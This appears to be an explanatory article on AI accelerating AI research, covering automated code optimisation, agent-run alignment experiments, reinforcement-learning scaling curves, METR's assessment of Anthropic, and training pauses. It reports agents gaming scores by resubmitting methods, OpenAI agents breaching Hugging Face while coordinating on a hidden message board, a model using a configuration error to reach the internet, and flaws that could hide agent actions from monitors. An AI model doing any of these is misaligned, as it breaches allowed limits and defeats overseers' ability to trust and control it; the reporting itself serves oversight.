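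The first row shows how a large speedup in one part of training can produce only a small speedup overall. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes 81% of its former time (1 ÷ 1.23), a saving of 19%. If that cut total training time by 1%, the calculation must originally have taken about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. But saving 1% of a very expensive training run is still worthwhile, and the search took days, whereas engineers take several months to do the same kind of work by hand.

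The method also seems to work outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source version, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

People still have to decide what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining the goals and constraints they gave it, often because early results showed that they had left out a requirement. AlphaEvolve also can't work on problems that need someone to run experiments by hand.

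### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The last column of the table applies each speedup to an imaginary training run that originally took an hour.

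| Who rewrote the code | Speedup | Time for a one-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times | 20 minutes |
| A skilled person, after four to eight hours | About 4 times | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times | 69 seconds |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns against reading the 52-times figure as a speedup for real training. The number depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came from code that experts had already tuned, which is closer to a real training run. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all began with the same code. A person who reaches a 4-times speedup in a day might get much further in a month, so the comparison with people is less complete.

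Several features make this task well suited to trial and error. Claude quickly gets a numerical score instead of a pass or fail, so even an attempt that makes the code 2% faster gives useful information. A bad change wastes only the time it took to test, because Claude can go back to the previous version. Speedups also multiply, so ten changes that each make the code 1.5 times faster would together make it about 58 times faster.

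The correctness checks matter as much as the timing, because without them a program that skipped the training would get the best time. An automated search can exploit gaps in these checks, just as reinforcement learning does.

### Research with a fixed score

In a harder kind of task, people decide how results are scored but let the AI choose the method. In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized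 models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests for harmful help. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any score, and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests:

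share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one test and 2% on another, the ordinary average is 26% but the geometric mean is 10% (the square root of 0.5 × 0.02). A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored 0 overall, and one that significantly damaged the model's general ability was disqualified.

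For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that they had changed the model's behaviour and not just its scores on the tests they were working on.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could try, fail and revise, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

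The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. If all 150 were equally good and the scoring error was typically two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Some agents exploited this luck by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods (2.4%), and 26 were of this kind.

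In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to a model helping to build its successor, but it covers only part of the process. The early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and the test did not cover problems outside the ten. As in the rest of the study, Anthropic was testing its own models.

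All of this depends on having a test for the behaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research deals with questions that have no clear test, where agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. More attempts wouldn't help then, because nobody could tell which ones had succeeded.

### Choosing the next step

Research also involves deciding what to try next, and Anthropic has tested this separately. It found 129 moments where a researcher had gone off course in records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

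The judge preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

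How a model would compare with people overall depends on how often people go wrong. Taking 64% for the poor choices and 20% for the strong ones, the model would have the better step in this share of cases:

0.64 × share of poor choices + 0.20 × share of strong choices

If researchers choose poorly one time in ten, the model's step would be better about 24% of the time. Researchers would have to choose poorly more than two times in three for the model's step to be better more than half the time. This calculation is rough because most choices are neither clearly poor nor clearly strong.

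The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 20% result is also evidence against the judge simply favouring Claude. But the judge could see only the results of the researcher's choice, because nobody tried the model's suggestion.

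### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate funds for GPUs. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as a conference submission.

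The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

Both agents started with sensible ideas and gave up on them too quickly. The one working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours testing three methods, but chose one after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after tests too small to be conclusive, then spent the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Neither agent used half of its $3,000.

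The agents also rarely started again, even though they could launch a copy of the model with no memory of the failed approach. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. The software made it easy to go back, but an agent still had to recognise that its whole approach had failed.

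Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could serve as a reward for training better researchers, if the reviews are reliable. Their experiment can't show whether the reviews are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the result didn't depend on one model or set of tools. When the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

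### How much of the research AI leads

AI companies see much more of this work than outsiders do, but they have an interest in how it looks. All the figures in this table come from Anthropic.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | AI ratings of Slack messages and other internal records |
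| Code added to Anthropic's main codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Records of who wrote each line |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude judge |
| Staff output compared with having no AI | – | About 4 times, March 2026 | Median estimate from 130 employees |

The first row uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no people involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

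The 26% is therefore compatible with the two rejected papers, because Claude can lead a quarter of the tasks in a project while people choose the project and judge the results. Anthropic's "open-ended" coding tasks are also much narrower than a research question. In one, Claude took two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally have taken a person two or three days. The cause was unknown at first, but it was easy to tell whether a fix had worked because the crashes would stop.

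The index is a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that AI companies have no standard way to measure AI's share of R&D work, and that an AI system may be a poor judge of AI-generated work. Anthropic also thinks the fourfold figure from staff estimates is somewhat too high. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

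The success rate is the best indication of how often people have to step in. A session counted as successful only if Claude clearly finished the task without correction, so about a quarter of the most open-ended sessions still failed or needed help. Anthropic says its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year.

Safety monitoring involves people much less often. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. Mint reports that a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

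## Estimating how fast systems may improve

Running a thousand times as many attempts doesn't make a model a thousand times as capable. Averaging a thousand times as many independent samples makes an update only about 32 times as accurate (the square root of 1,000), and many of the extra attempts repeat what earlier ones showed. A fixed set of problems also runs out, because a problem the model always solves no longer changes its weights. To forecast what more training will achieve, a developer needs to measure how results change with the amount of training.

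### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues looked for this relationship in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained language models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far.
- R is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
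- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B is an exponent that sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

The table works this out for an imaginary model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70%.

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 2 |
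|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1% | 20.5% | 0.01% |
| 1/10 | 9% | 24.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 69.5% | 99.99% |

With B = 1, the gain from a thousandfold increase in compute depends on the starting point. Going from a hundredth of the midpoint to ten times the midpoint raises the pass rate by 45 points, but another thousandfold increase adds less than 5. In one comparison, the exponent for Khatri and colleagues' best method was about 2, which gives a steeper rise and an earlier levelling-off.

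The researchers' main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with eight billion weights. They fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it predicted that the pass rate would level off at 64.5%. It levelled off near 65%. A power law, the kind of curve usually fitted to pre-training, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

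This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute. Someone planning next year's training may want a forecast for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. The formula also assumes that the model and the training problems stay the same, which they rarely do for long.

### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training method, and developers can raise it. One of the largest gains came from correcting a rounding problem. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the weights run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Keeping more digits in the last step of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Before the fix, a developer could easily have mistaken 52% for the limit of the model's ability.

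A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it surpassed the eight-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Larger batches raised the ceiling, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The distinction isn't always clear, because when Khatri and colleagues removed the improvements from their finished method one at a time, most of the removals, including that of the rounding fix, made little difference to the ceiling.

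A method with a higher ceiling can look worse at first. Suppose two methods start at 20% and both have an exponent of 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 5,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 35% to 28%. They are equal at 45% after 5,000, and after 50,000 the second leads by 65% to 49%. A developer who picked the leader after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the method with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with batch size and the length of attempts.

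### What Xiaomi's money bought

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the score of Xiaomi's larger model on DeepSWE, the test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during $2.6 million of reinforcement learning, or about $183,000 a point. The smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, or about $53,000 a point. Each run eliminated about a third of the model's failures. The smaller model finished 7.3 points above the larger one's starting score, so on this test the training more than made up for the difference in size.

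We can't tell from these figures alone what another $2.6 million would buy. Suppose the larger model's curve has an exponent of 1. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of 75 could both pass through 58.4 at the start and 72.6 at the end. But spending ten times as much, $26 million, from the same starting point would give a score of about 93 with the higher ceiling and just under 75 with the lower one. The scores in between rose steadily with spending, which gives no sign of a ceiling just above 72.6, but telling the two curves apart would take a careful fit or a longer run.

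### More training or more thinking

A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model write more before it answers. Researchers call the computing used to produce answers *inference*. In November 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared a model's gains from extra inference with its gains from extra reinforcement learning.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take a second 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning, or about 10,000 times as much in total.

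The 10,000 is rounded. Without rounding, the o1 readings give about 4,300. A later chart, which follows o1 and its successor o3 from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase, gives about 7,400. Ord's argument would be much the same with either number.

One possible reason for the poor return is that attempts get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts, and each attempt still ends in a single score.

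Ord's argument about compute depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does. He estimates that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same benefit as letting the model write three times as much. The table shows how such an increase changes total training compute, including pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute is multiplied by |
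|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | Equal | 1.8 |
| Equal | 10 times | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 |

The early increases added little to the total because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading developers weren't far behind. He expected further increases to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before they became too expensive. The remaining source of gains would then be longer thinking, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

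Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already sometimes do, but argues that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. It also considers the 10,000 figure uncertain, because the figure comes from slopes read off a few points on charts with little detail.

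Better training methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, the 10,000 in Ord's comparison would fall to 100, and reinforcement learning would match inference.

The reply also questions how long inference will stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. That is roughly fivefold a year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If the trend held, a job that costs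 $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

Ord's claim is stronger as a warning against expecting progress from larger training budgets alone than as a forecast of overall progress. Developers also improve their methods and tasks, which the curve holds fixed.

### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Improving the methods takes research, and AI now does much of the work in AI research. How much this speeds up research depends on the parts that stay slow. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. Writing code and analysing results take eight of them, and people spend the other two deciding what to try and checking the conclusions. If AI does the eight days of work 50 times faster, that work takes 0.16 days. The human work still takes two days, so the whole cycle takes 2.16 days and is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time,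 the cycle would be only five times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (unchanged share + accelerated share ÷ its speedup)

| Share that stays at its old speed | Overall speedup if the rest runs 50 times faster | Most it could ever be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 14.5 times | 20 times |

Limited computing power can leave a large share of the research cycle unchanged. If half the cycle is a training run on a fixed number of chips, an agent that writes the code in minutes still has to wait for the run. Adding agents may lengthen the wait, because they all need the same chips for their experiments. Agents can shorten the wait by finding ways to test ideas with less compute, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale when it sped up part of Gemini's training. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research,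 the pace would depend entirely on how much compute was available and how quickly the AI found better ways to use it.

Experiments that depend on slow processes, such as growing cells, are harder to shorten, and observing the effects of taking a drug for decades takes decades. AI research has few delays of this kind, which is one reason to expect AI to speed up AI research more than medical research.

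Human judgement is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company says that its agents now produce code faster than people can review it, and that staff have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. It has given part of the reviewing to Claude, which relieves some of the pressure. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, leaving the rest for someone else to catch.

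Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks, but people also take on new tasks when labour becomes cheap. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so although it was useful, it didn't bring the next model four years closer.

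This helps explain why measures of AI's effect differ so much. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. An outside review later in the year estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures don't contradict each other, because speeding up 57% of the work eightfold would double the overall pace.

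### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI could double the pace of research without the pace continuing to rise. For AI to keep accelerating its own development, each new model has to speed up research by a larger factor than the work required for the next improvement grows. For example, if the first improvement takes 12 months and each new model makes research 1.5 times faster than the one before, the second improvement will take less than 12 months only if it requires less than 1.5 times as much work as the first.

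| Work needed for each improvement, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

AI speeds up research by the same amount in every row, but progress accelerates only in the first. So a company could truthfully report that AI was doing more of its research every year even if its models were improving at a constant rate.

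Anthropic argues that acceleration is likely. It believes most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while new ideas as important as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) come years apart. Claude is already good at the routine work, so even if it never learns to choose research directions well, each person can direct much more of that work than before. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks models can't yet create their successors without human involvement but may soon be able to.

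The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The main result, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

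METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

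Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of progress, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. What used to be a year's progress would take about 11 months at 1.1 times the earlier rate, eight and a half at 1.4 times, and four at 2.9 times. The estimate also depends on the baseline, because if progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

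Estimates also depend heavily on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a steady pace with one sudden jump, at Mythos Preview, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. He says that a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. But the extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising, and METR's figures cover one company for about a year.

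Few outsiders can check those figures, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what caused the speedup could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially and leaves readers relying on METR's judgement.

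METR found that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers and rarely makes major contributions alone, which is consistent with reviewers rejecting the two conference papers. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in this conclusion.

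On this evidence, AI has probably made Anthropic's research substantially faster. Whether this speedup will lead to further speedups is much less certain, because nobody has published a good measurement of how quickly further improvements are getting harder to make. Two or three more assessments like METR's, using the same method, would show whether the pace had stayed at about double or risen again.

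### What the trend lines show

Public trends are easier to check. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours a year after that.

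These three examples don't show acceleration by themselves. Going from four minutes to 90 in the first year means doubling every 2.7 months, but going from 90 minutes to 12 hours in the second means doubling only every four months. The faster trend comes from comparing many models over a longer period, so a forecast shouldn't depend on just a few models.

The choice of trend makes a large difference within two years. The table extends both trends from 12 hours in March 2026, counting a working week as 40 hours.

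| Doubling time | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 29 hours | 96 hours, or 2.4 weeks |
| 4 months | 57 hours | 457 hours, or 11 weeks |

By the end of 2027, both trends reach tasks that take a person weeks, which is also Anthropic's forecast if the trend holds. One trend gives two weeks and the other nearly three months. METR may not be able to tell which is right, because it is running out of tasks long enough to test new systems. It could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

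Task length can also double without general ability doubling. The measure relies on tasks with clear results and requires success only half the time, which isn't enough for most jobs. A model that completes 12-hour programming tasks may still be poor at choosing which program to write. Capability indices combine scores from many benchmarks on one scale, which lets researchers compare models with no tests in common, but nearly all those benchmarks also measure work that is easy to check. METR warns that focusing on such work may exaggerate the real improvement.

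Neither kind of trend can show what caused it. A line could become steeper because AI wrote better training code, or because a company bought more chips, hired more people, built more practice tasks or trained on problems similar to the test. METR needed Anthropic's compute and staffing records to separate some of these causes, and still couldn't do so precisely. Nor would a steady line prove that AI was contributing nothing. AI's help might be making up for improvements that were getting harder to find, as in the second row of the earlier example.

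### Testing and oversight at this pace

Faster development leaves less time to check each model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% in that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models that the company had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models' catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

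Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had set up a message board and worked together on the attack, apparently without OpenAI knowing. At the time, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but has since expanded that monitoring.

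OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured the environments in which they practise, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September it stopped training its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces that pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

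Anthropic announced a different kind of delay on 30 November, a six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its next model's weights and better alignment (behaviour that matches what people intend). He says no incident prompted the decision. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

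| Pause | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Delayed until January at the earliest |

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help to build its successors. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before it speeds up the next round of development. Task length has been doubling every four months, so two weeks is about a ninth of the doubling time. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, which would be between half and three-quarters of the doubling time. He says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

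The longer a company waits, the further it falls behind competitors that don't. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore wants the law to require every developer to assess risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it.

Fast trial and error can help with security too. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of restricted environments, and the agents found flaws the company hadn't known about. It says it fixed these before training resumed. But this kind of search finds only the weaknesses that the agents happen to test and report. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several others, including one that could have let agents hide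 hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified the repairs.
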